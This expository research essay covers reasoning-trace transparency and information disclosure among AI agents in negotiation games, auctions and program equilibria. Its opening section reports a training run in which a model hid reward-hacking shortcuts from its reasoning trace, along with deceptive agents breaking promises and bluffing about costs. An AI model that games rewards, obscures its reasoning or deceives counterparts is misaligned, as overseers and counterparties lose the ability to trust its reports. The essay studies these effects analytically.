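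A training run for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, whose safety approach Dragan and Popa (2026) describe in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, shows how quickly a reasoning trace can become less informative when its contents have consequences. During the run, a penalty for unintended shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

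At the end, the model still mentioned 63.6% of the shortcuts. If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The model seems to have written much less about shortcuts while still mentioning most of them at least once. Google's run was small and not part of any production model, so the size of the effect could be quite different elsewhere.

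Training changes the model over many examples, whereas a counterpart who refuses to cooperate affects only the current game. Google's result therefore applies most directly if developers train agents in games where others can read their traces. Something similar could happen without such training if developers keep the agents that earn the most, because those might be the ones with the most misleading traces.

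A model might also adapt within a single game if its prompt reveals that the counterpart will read the trace. People do this with much cruder signals. For example, buyers hurried their answers because sellers could see their response times. Some models can control their traces better than others. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores highest of all current models on CoTControl, which tests this ability, and that Google's models generally do better on it than OpenAI's. An honest-looking trace is less reassuring when the model can control it, even though the model won't necessarily use that control to deceive.

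In a repeated game, a counterpart who sees both an agent's trace and its later action can punish the agent when the two don't match, which gives the agent some reason to be honest. Google's run penalized mentioning a shortcut but had no comparable penalty for hiding one.

The results on messages in the Gemma experiment suggest where such punishment could work, since a reasoning trace written to impress the counterpart is much like a message. In the two-player dilemma, deceptive agents broke 84% of their promises to cooperate, and their partners stopped trusting them. In simulated populations where successful types spread, letting agents send messages drove deceptive agents out.

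The result was very different in a four-player game where agents either harvested apples or cleaned up the pollution that stopped apples from growing. Tirapongprasert and colleagues placed one deceptive agent among three benevolent ones.

| Average earnings per round | No messages | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive agent | 3.76 | 7.13 |
| Each benevolent agent | 2.14 | 1.38 |
| Group total | 10.18 | 11.27 |

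In 43% of the rounds when deceptive agents harvested, they had claimed they would clean. The others could not exclude a liar from the harvest, and if they stopped cleaning, they would ruin the supply for themselves too. The group's total earnings rose even though three of its four members were worse off. Misleading reasoning traces could do similar damage in groups that can't exclude a free-rider.

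Telling agents to be honest may not solve the problem. *Trilemma* compared agents from five models with and without an honesty instruction. Of the 100 agents that received the instruction, 28 made false claims and 38 misdirected the others, compared with 30 and 34 without it. These differences are small enough to be noise.

### Private information in the trace

An honest trace can also harm the agent that wrote it. A buyer's agent must consider its price limit when deciding whether to accept an offer, so the limit is likely to appear in its trace. A seller who reads it can then charge more. The agents in *Trilemma* faced a similar conflict, because fully explaining their choice in the trace would have revealed the reason they were supposed to keep confidential.

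Even a plan to cooperate can be worth hiding. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026), Gemini agents bid for shares of a resource. Each agent paid its bid and received a share proportional to it. If two agents each value the whole resource at 2, each earns 0.5 when both bid 0.5, and 0.9 when both bid 0.1. The agents read in their prompt that everyone would gain if they all lowered their bids.

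In one game, the first agent bid 0.1 and the second bid 0.2. The first agent explained that it would stay at 0.1 and hope the other would come down to match it. It added that even if the other stayed at 0.2, it would still earn more than at the start. Neither agent could see the other's reasoning. If the second agent had read this explanation, it would have known that it could stay at 0.2 without immediate retaliation. Assuming it also valued the resource at 2, it would have earned 1.13 by staying and only 0.9 by matching. Its best reply would have been to bid about 0.35, which would have earned it 1.21 and reduced the first agent's earnings to 0.35, below the 0.5 that agent earned at the start.

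The first agent could have protected itself by also explaining how it would respond to a higher bid. It had instructions to punish exploitation but mentioned only patience in its explanation. A counterpart who reads a reasoning trace learns what the agent considered on that occasion, but may not learn how it would respond to exploitation.

Revealing private information can also help both sides. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), two agents with private projects negotiated over shared resources. In one competitive version, showing both agents each other's full project specifications reduced overdraw, where the agents together claim too much, from 11.2% to 3.8%, and raised efficiency from 78.1% to 89.0%. The researchers supplied the specifications, so neither agent could distort them, and both agents' information was revealed at once. A reasoning trace guarantees neither accuracy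 nor mutual disclosure. Speculation did not help the agents as accurate facts had. When the researchers asked each agent to reason about the other's likely strategy before submitting its decision, results got worse, and the share of optimal outcomes fell to 16.3%.

### Visible, hidden and fabricated traces

No published experiment appears to compare how AI agents with conflicting interests behave when their counterparts see a real reasoning trace, a fabricated one, or none at all. Guzman Piedrahita et al. and Yao et al. both kept agents from reading each other's reasoning. Any conclusion about the effect of showing traces must therefore be inferred from related evidence.

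The most relevant experiments had mixed results. Kundu and colleagues found that models earned more in a prisoner's dilemma after reading each other's answers and reasoning on exam questions. However, that reasoning was not about the game, so it revealed no plans, and the models had no reason to distort it. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi and colleagues asked agents to announce both their intended actions and their reasoning before choosing. Sharing their reasoning did not make the agents do what they had announced, and their private plans often already included the deception. A counterpart who could read those plans would have had a clear warning, at least while the agents believed the plans were private.

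Judging by human experiments with noisy games, a genuine trace from an agent that doesn't adapt to its reader should work somewhat like the intentions that the computer displayed at Harvard, which raised cooperation substantially. If agents write their traces for an audience, the results should look more like those from Nottingham, where players stated their own intentions and most of their excuses were false. The comparison is imperfect because the Harvard players learned what their partner had intended only after both had moved.

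A direct test would need to separate the effect of reading a trace from the effect of knowing that someone will read it. Researchers could have agents write traces under a promise of privacy, then show them to some counterparts and not to others. In another condition, the agents would know from the start that their counterparts would read the traces. Researchers could also test how easily a liar could exploit the reader by showing counterparts fabricated traces that always favour cooperation. As in tests of announcements, some counterparts should receive irrelevant text of the same length.

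## Revealing goals and price limits in bargaining

Suppose a buyer tells their AI agent that they hope to pay $500 for a product but would go up to $1,000. The agent needs the higher figure to know when to walk away, but a seller who learns it can hold out for nearly $1,000. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun et al., 2026) uses this example to distinguish value discovery, which is finding a deal that leaves the parties better off, from value capture, which is getting a larger share of the gains. Knowing what the other side wants helps a negotiator do both.

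Take a seller whose cost is $60 and a buyer who values the good at $100. Any price in between leaves both better off, and the joint gains are $40 whatever the price. To measure how evenly a price *p* divides the gains, Erdogan and colleagues use the normalised Nash score,

4(*v* − *p*)(*p* − *c*)/(*v* − *c*)²,

where *v* is the buyer's value and *c* the seller's cost. At a price of 80, each side gains 20, and the score is 4 × 20 × 20/1,600 = 1. At 95, the buyer gains 5 and the seller 35, and the score is 0.44. Failing to agree scores 0. A low average can therefore come from lopsided deals or from missed ones.

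### Why information can hurt in a game

A person who decides alone, and decides well, never loses by learning more, because they can still do whatever they would have done without the information. For example, a shopper facing a fixed price of $80 can read a product review and, at worst, ignore it.

In a game, other players may respond to what a player knows or reveals. If a buyer reveals that an item is worth $100 to them, the seller may raise the price. Both sides can also lose if they learn that there is $40 to divide and each holds out for $30, because they then make no deal.

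Secrecy can also reduce earnings. Suppose the seller with a cost of 60 can name one final price, some buyers value the good at 100, and the rest value it at 70. Buyers accept any price up to their value. The table shows average earnings per buyer the seller meets.

| Buyers with a value of 100 | Values | Seller asks | Seller earns | Buyer earns | Joint gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | Hidden | 100 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
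| Half | Visible | 100 or 70 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| A fifth | Hidden | 70 | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| A fifth | Visible | 100 or 70 | 16 | 0 | 16 |

When half of the buyers have the high value, a seller who can't tell buyers apart asks for 100 and loses the low-value buyers. Disclosure makes sales to them possible, as visible response times did in an earlier example. When only a fifth have the high value, the seller already sells to everyone at 70, so disclosure only transfers money from buyers to the seller.

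Both effects can occur at once in real markets. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) cites a field experiment by Dubé and Misra in which a machine-learning system set prices for each customer. They estimated that, compared with the best single price, personalised prices would raise profit by 19% and cut consumers' total gains by 23%, although more than 60% of consumers would pay less.

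### Why hidden values block some good trades

The seller in the table loses sales by using a crude rule, a single take-it-or-leave-it price. But in 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no rule can secure every mutually beneficial trade when each side's value for the item is private and it is uncertain whether a trade would benefit both. Their result assumes that taking part is voluntary and that no outsider adds money.

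Suppose the seller's cost *c* and the buyer's value *v* are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Both players write down a price, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. In one equilibrium, sellers who have a chance of trading ask for 2*c*/3 + 25, and buyers who have a chance of trading bid 2*v*/3 + 8⅓.

A seller with a cost of 60 asks for 65. A buyer with a value of 100 bids 75, so they trade at 70. But a buyer with a value of 80 bids only about 62, which is below the ask, so they don't trade and miss a gain of 20. Bidding 80 would have secured this trade, but a buyer who always bid their full value would pay more in every trade that would have happened anyway. Players in this equilibrium trade only when the value exceeds the cost by at least 25. They get 84% of the possible gains on average, and Myerson and Satterthwaite showed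 that no other rule does better in this case.

Disclosing the true values removes this obstacle, but it also shows each side how much it could demand.

### Testing different levels of disclosure

Erdogan and colleagues tested which effect is larger for language models. The ten models were GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.1, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5.5, Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.7. In the main experiments, each model played against copies of itself, with instructions to maximise its own gain. The researchers varied how much each agent's prompt revealed about the others.

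| Market | Least disclosure | Coarse disclosure adds | Full disclosure adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents trade goods | Own values | Which goods the counterpart prefers | Counterpart's exact values |
| A buyer and a seller bargain over one item | Own value or cost, and the range it came from | That a profitable price exists | Counterpart's exact value or cost |
| Three buyers and three sellers take part in an auction | Own value or cost | Buyers ranked by value, sellers ranked by cost | Everyone's exact value or cost |

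This is verified disclosure, because the agents could not alter what the prompts revealed. In the trading and bargaining games, they could also exchange messages, which were cheap talk.

### When a ranking is enough

In the trading game, each agent starts with several units of one good and a single unit of another, and prefers the good that the other agent has plenty of. For example, agent A might have three units of X and one of Y, while agent B has one of X and three of Y. A values X at 5 a unit and Y at 95. B values X at 55 and Y at 45.

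| A gives | B gives | A gains | B gains | Joint gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 X | 3 Y | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| 3 X | 1 Y | 80 | 120 | 200 |

Knowing how each agent ranks the goods is enough to find the better trade. If A prefers Y and B prefers X, every one-for-one swap of A's X for B's Y benefits both, however strong their preferences are, so swapping as many units as possible gives the highest joint gains.

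B can also see from the exact values that A wants Y enough to give up three units of X for one of Y. Proposing that trade raises B's gain by 90 and cuts A's by 190. Erdogan and colleagues call a counteroffer extractive if it increases the proposer's gain but reduces joint gains compared with the offer it replaces.

They ran 90 such markets for each model and level of disclosure, with up to eight messages in each negotiation. The table shows the share of the maximum joint gains that four of the models achieved.

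| Model | Rankings | Exact values |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |

GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.1 found nearly all the gains with rankings, so exact values could add little except ways to claim a larger share. Both models did worse with exact values, as did Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Luna missed about 30% of the gains with rankings and found better trades with exact values. Grok 4.3 also did better with exact values.

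In markets where B had the greater opportunity to extract, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 both averaged 0.63 extractive counteroffers per negotiation when shown only rankings. With exact values, GPT-6 Sol averaged 1.50 and Claude Opus 5.5 1.13. For GPT-6 Sol, B's gain rose by 11.1% of the maximum joint gains and A's fell by 22.5%, so joint gains fell. GPT-6 Luna also made more extractive counteroffers, but its joint gains rose. With Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.3, both agents gained from full disclosure.

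The prompt encouraged hard bargaining by instructing agents not to accept an offer merely because it was profitable and not to treat equal gains as a goal. Agents with less aggressive instructions might make better use of exact values.

Knowing exact values can also help an agent resist a bad offer. In one negotiation with full disclosure, a GPT-5.1 agent called its counteroffer "more balanced", although it would have raised its own share of the gains from 26.7% to 93.3%. The counterpart objected, and the two agents settled on a more even deal.

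Rankings are less useful when there are many goods. Erdogan and colleagues repeated the game with ten goods, in markets where the two sides would achieve only 43–72% of the maximum joint gain if each gave the other everything it had more of. The agents had to work out which goods to leave out of the trade, and a ranking doesn't show how much each transfer matters. All ten models proposed better trades with exact values than with rankings, and nine achieved higher joint gains. GPT-5.1's gains rose from 63.8% to 80.4% of the maximum, while GPT-6 Sol's hardly changed. These results come from only six basic markets, each run twice with the names of the goods swapped.

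Conversation can partly replace disclosure. In the two-good game, raising the message limit from two to twelve increased GPT-5.1's joint gains by 30.6 percentage points when agents knew only their own values, but by 2.8 points when they knew everything.

### More deals, less even ones

In the bargaining game, the price affects only how the two sides divide the gains. Erdogan and colleagues used 15 pairs of cost and value, and each model played every pair both with the seller starting and with the buyer starting. Revealing exact values led some models to make more deals, but those deals split the gains much less evenly.

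| Model and message limit | Disclosure | Negotiations that ended in a deal | Average Nash score of those deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, four messages | Coarse | 70% | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.1, four messages | Full | 93% | 0.24 |
| Grok 4.7, six messages | Coarse | 80% | 0.89 |
| Grok 4.7, six messages | Full | 100% | 0.17 |

With disclosure, Grok 4.7's average score fell from 0.71 to 0.17, counting failed negotiations as zero. If the seller's cost is 60 and the buyer's value is 100, a score of 0.17 corresponds to a price of about 98 or 62, which gives one side nearly all the gain. Joint gains nevertheless reached their maximum, because every pair made a deal. Disclosure therefore improved Grok 4.7's results when measured by total gains, but worsened them when measured by how evenly those gains were divided.

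The agent who starts has the advantage because it also makes the last offer. In a two-message game, a seller who knows that the buyer's value is 100 can ask for 99, and the buyer must either accept a gain of 1 or refuse and get nothing. A seller who doesn't know the value has to leave more room for error. When GPT-5.1 sellers started, revealing exact values raised their average share of the gains from 68.8% to 97.3%. When buyers started, it lowered the sellers' share from 27.4% to 0.4%.

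Longer negotiations usually produced more even deals. With exact values, GPT-6 Sol's completed deals scored 0.06 on average with a two-message limit and 0.83 with a six-message limit. Claude Opus 5.5's average rose from 0.24 to 0.92. The starting agent still made the last offer, so in theory it kept its advantage, but most models exploited it less. Grok 4.7 was an exception. Its sellers got 98.7% of the gains when they started and 17.4% when they didn't. At six messages, full disclosure improved the overall score for seven of the ten models and lowered it for GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.7.

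Revealing exact values is particularly useful when the range of profitable prices is narrow, because bluffing can easily prevent a deal. In one negotiation without disclosure, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller had a cost of 22.4 and a GPT-5.1 buyer had a value of 26.6. The buyer offered 25. The seller noted in its private explanation that this would be profitable, but told the buyer that 25 was below its cost. In its own explanation, the buyer used this claim to estimate that the cost was somewhat above 25. The buyer raised its offer to 26, the seller refused, and both got nothing. A buyer who could see the true cost would have known that the claim was false.

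Some of Claude Sonnet 5's failures had nothing to do with the counterpart. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) lists individual rationality, which includes refusing deals that leave one worse off, among the abilities that such bargaining requires. Claude Sonnet 5 knew its own value or cost, but it tried to accept a loss-making price in 13 of 180 negotiations with least or coarse disclosure. It never did so in 90 negotiations with full disclosure. In 11 of the 13 cases, its written explanation recommended rejecting the offer. The response format put the decision before the explanation, so the model may have noticed its mistake too late.

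### How exact values stop profitable auction trades

Disclosure did the most harm in the auctions. Three buyers each wanted one unit of a good, and three sellers each had one to sell. Each buyer and seller submitted one price, all at the same time. The auction then paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. A pair traded at the midpoint if the bid was at least as high as the asking price.

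Consider the seller with a cost of 60 and the buyer with a value of 100, leaving the other players aside. With exact values, a trade can fail as follows:

1. The buyer sees that the seller would profit from any price above 60, and bids 70.
2. The seller sees that the buyer would profit from any price below 100, and asks for 90.
3. The auction compares the two prices. Because 70 is below 90, there is no trade, and the pair loses the whole gain of 40.

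Each demand would have been sensible if the other side had given way. A buyer and seller trade only if the buyer's discount (value minus bid) and the seller's mark-up (asking price minus cost) add up to no more than the gap between value and cost. In the example, the discount and mark-up are 30 each, for a total of 60, and the gap is only 40, so the two don't trade.

Now suppose the players see only the rankings. The buyer knows that no other buyer values the good more, but a bid of 70 could easily be below the seller's cost. A cautious buyer might bid 85 and a cautious seller might ask for 75, so they would trade at 80. The players learn from the rankings who should trade with whom, and they keep their demands modest because they are unsure of the exact figures.

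The models' prices fit this explanation. With exact values, every model raised its mark-ups as a seller, and every model except Gemini 3.7 Flash increased its discounts as a buyer. The auction still paired the right buyers with the right sellers. Whichever kind of information the models had, they would have achieved more than 99% of the available gains if every profitable pair had traded. Nearly all the losses came from pairs whose prices didn't meet.

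| Model | Gains with rankings | Gains with exact values |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

Nine of the ten models did worse with exact values, the exception being Gemini 3.7 Flash.

Whether revealing exact values helps depends on the gap between the buyer's value and the seller's cost. If the gap is only 4, a buyer who bids 5 below value and a seller who asks 5 above cost will not trade, and exact values help by showing both players how little room they have. With a gap of 40, the same caution does no harm, but players who see the exact values are tempted to demand far more. Full disclosure increased the number of completed trades for several models in markets where the last profitable pair had a gap of 2 to 8. Where that gap was 35 to 50, full disclosure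 reduced the number for nine models and made no difference for Claude Sonnet 5.

Revealing exact values led to more deals for some models in the bargaining game and fewer in the auction. This is probably because agents could answer an excessive demand with a counteroffer when bargaining, but had only one attempt in the auction. Dylan Walsh, writing for the MIT Sloan School of Management, describes a similar risk in an international competition in which people wrote prompts for AI negotiators. Aggressive agents sometimes got strong terms but were more likely to end up without a deal.

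It is uncertain how often a given model would repeat these results, because the reported margins of error reflect differences between markets, not between repeated answers to the same prompt. Erdogan and colleagues also set the models to low reasoning effort, and the auction prompt asked for just one sentence of reasoning. An agent that thought for longer might realise that its counterpart was about to make an equally greedy demand.

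### When different models meet

In a real market, an agent will often face another agent that runs on a different model, so Erdogan and colleagues tested every pairing of four of their models (Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5). The table shows how much results changed between coarse and full disclosure. The trade and auction columns are in percentage points of the maximum joint gains, and the bargaining columns are in hundredths of the Nash score.

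| Pairing | Trade, B can extract more | Bargaining, small gap | Bargaining, large gap | Auction, large gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 | −2.0 | +59.9 | −25.4 | −8.6 |
| GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash | −9.6 | +38.1 | −13.3 | −17.9 |
| GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.3 | −0.9 | +7.7 | −28.4 | −16.5 |
| Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.7 Flash | −1.1 | +64.1 | +5.2 | −15.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash | −0.2 | +74.4 | +1.7 | −5.2 |
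| Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.3 | +18.9 | +77.7 | +8.8 | −10.2 |

Every pairing did better with exact values in bargaining with a small gap, and worse with them in auctions with a large gap. In bargaining with a large gap, the three pairings that included GPT-5.1 did worse with exact values, while the other three did slightly better.

Testing a model against copies of itself doesn't always predict how it will do against other models. Gemini 3.7 Flash was the only model that gained from full disclosure when its copies met in auctions, but every pairing of it with a different model lost overall from disclosure.

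### When only one side knows

In all these comparisons, both sides received the same kind of information. When only one side learned the other's exact values in the bargaining game, whether it gained depended on who made the offers. When sellers started a two-message negotiation, every model's sellers earned more with exact values than with coarse information, even if the buyer learned nothing. When buyers started, giving exact values only to the sellers left the sellers' earnings unchanged or lower for nine of the ten models. A seller who can only accept or reject has little use for the buyer's value, since accepting any price above cost earns more than rejecting it.

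Uninformed agents didn't know that their counterpart had seen their values. They also had less information than agents in the coarse condition, who knew that a profitable price existed, so the comparison changes two things at once.

In the auctions, every agent submitted a price and so could use what it knew. Erdogan and colleagues tested four models in 15 markets where all agents saw the rankings and knew which side had the exact values. For all four models, giving the exact values only to sellers raised the sellers' share of the gains, and giving them only to buyers lowered it. An agent that reveals its limit to a counterpart that doesn't reveal its own should therefore expect to do worse if the counterpart can name a price. It could reduce this risk by revealing its limit only if the other side does too.

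### Giving exact values to a mediator

Knowing agents' exact values helps in finding good trades, but a self-interested counterpart can exploit that information. One solution is to reveal the values only to a third party. Erdogan and colleagues tried this in 30 trading markets with four models. Another copy of the agents' model acted as a mediator and was instructed to maximise joint gains. It proposed a single trade, which each agent privately accepted or rejected.

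Mediators did best with exact values, achieving close to the maximum joint gains, while agents who negotiated directly did better with rankings than with exact values. With less information, direct negotiation worked better than mediation, because agents could learn from each other's offers while the mediator had to guess. The mediator also had a different goal and prompt from the negotiators, so differences in what they knew may not fully explain the results.

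The researchers also gave the mediator the true values. A real mediator would have to ask the agents for them, and even if it kept the answers from the counterpart, the agents could gain by lying. Suppose a mediator sets the price halfway between the seller's stated cost and the buyer's stated value. If the seller's cost is 60, the buyer values the good at 100, and both are honest, the buyer pays 80. By claiming a value of 70, the buyer would pay only 65. If the seller also exaggerated, the stated cost could exceed the buyer's stated value, and the mediator would find no deal. Myerson and Satterthwaite identified this problem.

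### Fair agents with different estimates

Agents may fail to agree even if both want a fair deal and know this about each other. In Xie's theoretical model, a seller's agent and a buyer's agent each estimate what the good is worth to the buyer. Suppose the good costs the seller 60, and both agents have instructions to split the gains equally. The seller's agent estimates the value at 110 and asks for 85. The buyer's agent estimates it at 90 and will pay at most 75. They don't trade, although any price between 60 and 90 would benefit both, even by the lower estimate.

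The agents already have the same goal but disagree about the value, so revealing their goals would not help here. Xie distinguishes proof of the estimate an agent received from proof of the rule it followed. If the buyer suspects the seller's agent of taking more than half, proof of the rule can show whether it did. If the buyer doubts the figure of 110, the seller's agent would have to prove that it received that estimate, though the estimate could still be wrong.

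Xie also finds that a market may have too little verification because sellers ignore what it saves buyers in checking offers, or too much when it helps sellers charge more.

### Agents bargaining for real people

In December 2025, Anthropic let 69 employees use Claude agents to bargain over their belongings. As Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes, Claude first interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. The agents then negotiated on Slack without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the participants exchanged the goods.

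Anthropic ran three more versions of the market for comparison. In two of the four versions, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, sellers with Opus got $2.68 more on average than sellers with Haiku, and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. The people who got worse deals didn't seem to notice. On a fairness scale where 4 was perfectly fair, participants rated deals 4.05 on average with Opus and 4.06 with Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one of these two versions and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results.

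Some agents gave away their users' limits. One Opus agent posted that it was looking for a bike and had up to $100 to spend. A seller's agent asked for $75 for an old folding bike, and they agreed on $65. In another version of the experiment, Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Anthropic varied the models but not what they disclosed, so there is no way to tell how much the announcement cost the buyer. The price difference suggests that the seller's model can matter at least as much as a buyer's stated budget.

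Agents have to learn what their users value before they can use that information in bargaining. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), agents traded books on behalf of employees in six offices after a chat of about five minutes with each. The agents' rankings matched their users' on 61% of pairs of books, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mainly because agents knew too little about their own users, not because they traded badly. More disclosure between agents would have done little to fix that lack of knowledge.

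In a larger comparison, Yale researchers ran 15,000 negotiations among five leading models to learn which does best when two agents bargain, and why, according to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026). In its December 2026 announcement, the university did not name the models or the winner.

### Secrets that agents give away

Coarse disclosure works only if agents can keep the exact figures secret. In *Got a Secret?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026) simulated a month on a social network with thousands of language-model agents. The agents violated privacy more in exchanges of several messages than in single-message tests. Bargaining nearly always takes several messages, so a model that keeps a price limit secret when asked once may still reveal it during a negotiation. In a test the AI Alignment Foundation reported in November 2026, agents gave secrets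 to peers that offered them help, so a counterpart may not even need to ask.

The buyer from the beginning of this section could protect the $1,000 limit by telling the agent that the limit is $700. The agent then could not reveal the true limit, but it would also reject every deal between $700 and $1,000.

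## Making the whole decision rule readable

The buyer's agent in the previous section had to keep its $1,000 limit secret because it could not tell how a seller would use the number. If it could read the seller's whole decision rule, it could find out before revealing anything. Unlike a stated intention, a readable rule shows how an agent would respond to each move its counterpart might make.

Revealing the whole decision rule changes a selfish player's incentives. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a selfish counterpart defects on an agent that is sure to cooperate. But suppose the agent reveals that its rule is to cooperate only with a counterpart whose own rule leads it to cooperate. The selfish counterpart then earns 3 points if it adopts a rule that cooperates and 1 point if it doesn't, so it does best to adopt one.

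Game theorists study readable decision rules in program games. Each player submits a computer program, which receives the other program's source code as input and then chooses the player's move. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player would gain by submitting a different one.

### Cooperating only with an exact copy

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program equilibrium*, started from the fact that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that can be compared with other files. The best-known program of this kind works as follows:

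1. Compare the counterpart's source code with its own.
2. If the two are identical, cooperate.
3. Otherwise, defect.

If both players submit this program, each earns 3. The program defects against every other program, so a player who submits anything else earns at most 1. The proof in *loebian cooperation version 2* needs only this step, because it covers every alternative. Two selfish players can therefore cooperate in a game they play only once, whereas a promise would work only if they cared about keeping it.

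The program is brittle for the same reason. If one player adds a space or renames a variable, both programs defect, although they follow the same rule. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. A player could add a list of other acceptable programs, but would have to choose them in advance.

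### Cooperating on proof

Barasz and colleagues studied programs that work out how the counterpart will behave. Their FairBot cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that the counterpart will cooperate with it, and otherwise it defects. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so it can't be exploited.

Two FairBots cooperate when they meet. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so each choice depends on a proof about the other. This circularity does not make them defect, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

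Let S be the statement "both programs cooperate". The code implies that if S has a proof, then S is true, because each program would find the proof and cooperate. By Löb's theorem, if a formal system that can do ordinary arithmetic can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true", it can also prove S. So a proof of S exists, and both programs find it and cooperate. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) derives the result in the same way.

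The theorem relies on a statement that refers to itself. Let L be the statement "if L has a proof, then S is true".

1. Suppose L has a proof.
2. The system can then also prove that L has a proof, because checking a proof is mechanical.
3. L and this fact together give a proof of S.
4. If S has a proof, S is true, as the code shows.
5. So if L has a proof, S is true. This is exactly what L states, so steps 1 to 4 amount to a proof of L.
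6. Since L has a proof, step 3 gives a proof of S.

A real program can't search forever, but Barasz and colleagues note that the result also holds for a FairBot that checks only proofs up to some length, if the limit is high enough. Two FairBots can also cooperate when they are written in different programming languages, or even when they use somewhat different systems of logic.

The wording of the rule matters. A program that cooperates *unless* it can prove that its counterpart will defect ends up defecting against its own copy, even though it sounds more generous than FairBot, because the same argument yields a proof that both will defect. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues solved the open problem of what happens when this program meets a FairBot with the same limit on proof length. Swapping the words "cooperate"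 and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other, and turns every proof into an equally long proof of the opposite claim. The two programs must therefore make opposite moves. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so FairBot must defect while the other program cooperates and loses out.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, although defecting would earn it more. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the counterpart would defect against a program that always defects before it will cooperate. The table shows how many points each program earns.

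| Program | Against its own copy | Against FairBot | Against "always cooperate" | Against "always defect" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-copy program | 3 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| FairBot | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Always cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Always defect | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

PrudentBot's extra check is hard because confirming that FairBot would defect against a defector means proving that FairBot's proof search would fail. That requires assuming that the proof system is consistent. Barasz and colleagues let PrudentBot use a slightly stronger system for this check. Duclaux and colleagues point out that the stronger system doesn't help a program with a limit on proof length, because proving that a search fails may take longer than the search itself, and how much longer is an open question in logic.

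Barasz and colleagues assume a perfectly reliable exchange of source code, and the searches could take impractically long. They do not conclude that intelligent agents will cooperate in one-shot dilemmas.

### Running the counterpart's program

A program could also run the counterpart's program to predict its move. But if each program starts by running the other, neither ever finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this with a program that, with a small probability, cooperates without running the counterpart's program. Otherwise, it simulates the counterpart's program playing against it and copies the counterpart's move.

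Suppose the probability is 5%. When two copies meet, each simulation starts another until one of them cooperates outright, which takes 20 programs on average. Each earlier program then copies that move, so both players always cooperate. A program that always defects earns 5 points 5% of the time and 1 point otherwise, an average of 1.2, which is less than it would earn from mutual cooperation. Unlike FairBot, this program occasionally cooperates with a defector.

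Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that simulation-based programs respond identically to any two programs that behave the same way, so renaming a variable makes no difference.

### Programs written by language models

Until recently, people had to write these programs by hand. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether language models could read and write them. Models first read 239 published strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate throughout ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the strategies' names were hidden, and 84% when every name in the code was replaced with a meaningless string. Models did worse on strategies that involved chance. Today's models are much better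 at reading code, so these figures probably understate what they can do. But the test was easier than a real program game, because the partner's behaviour was fixed and known.

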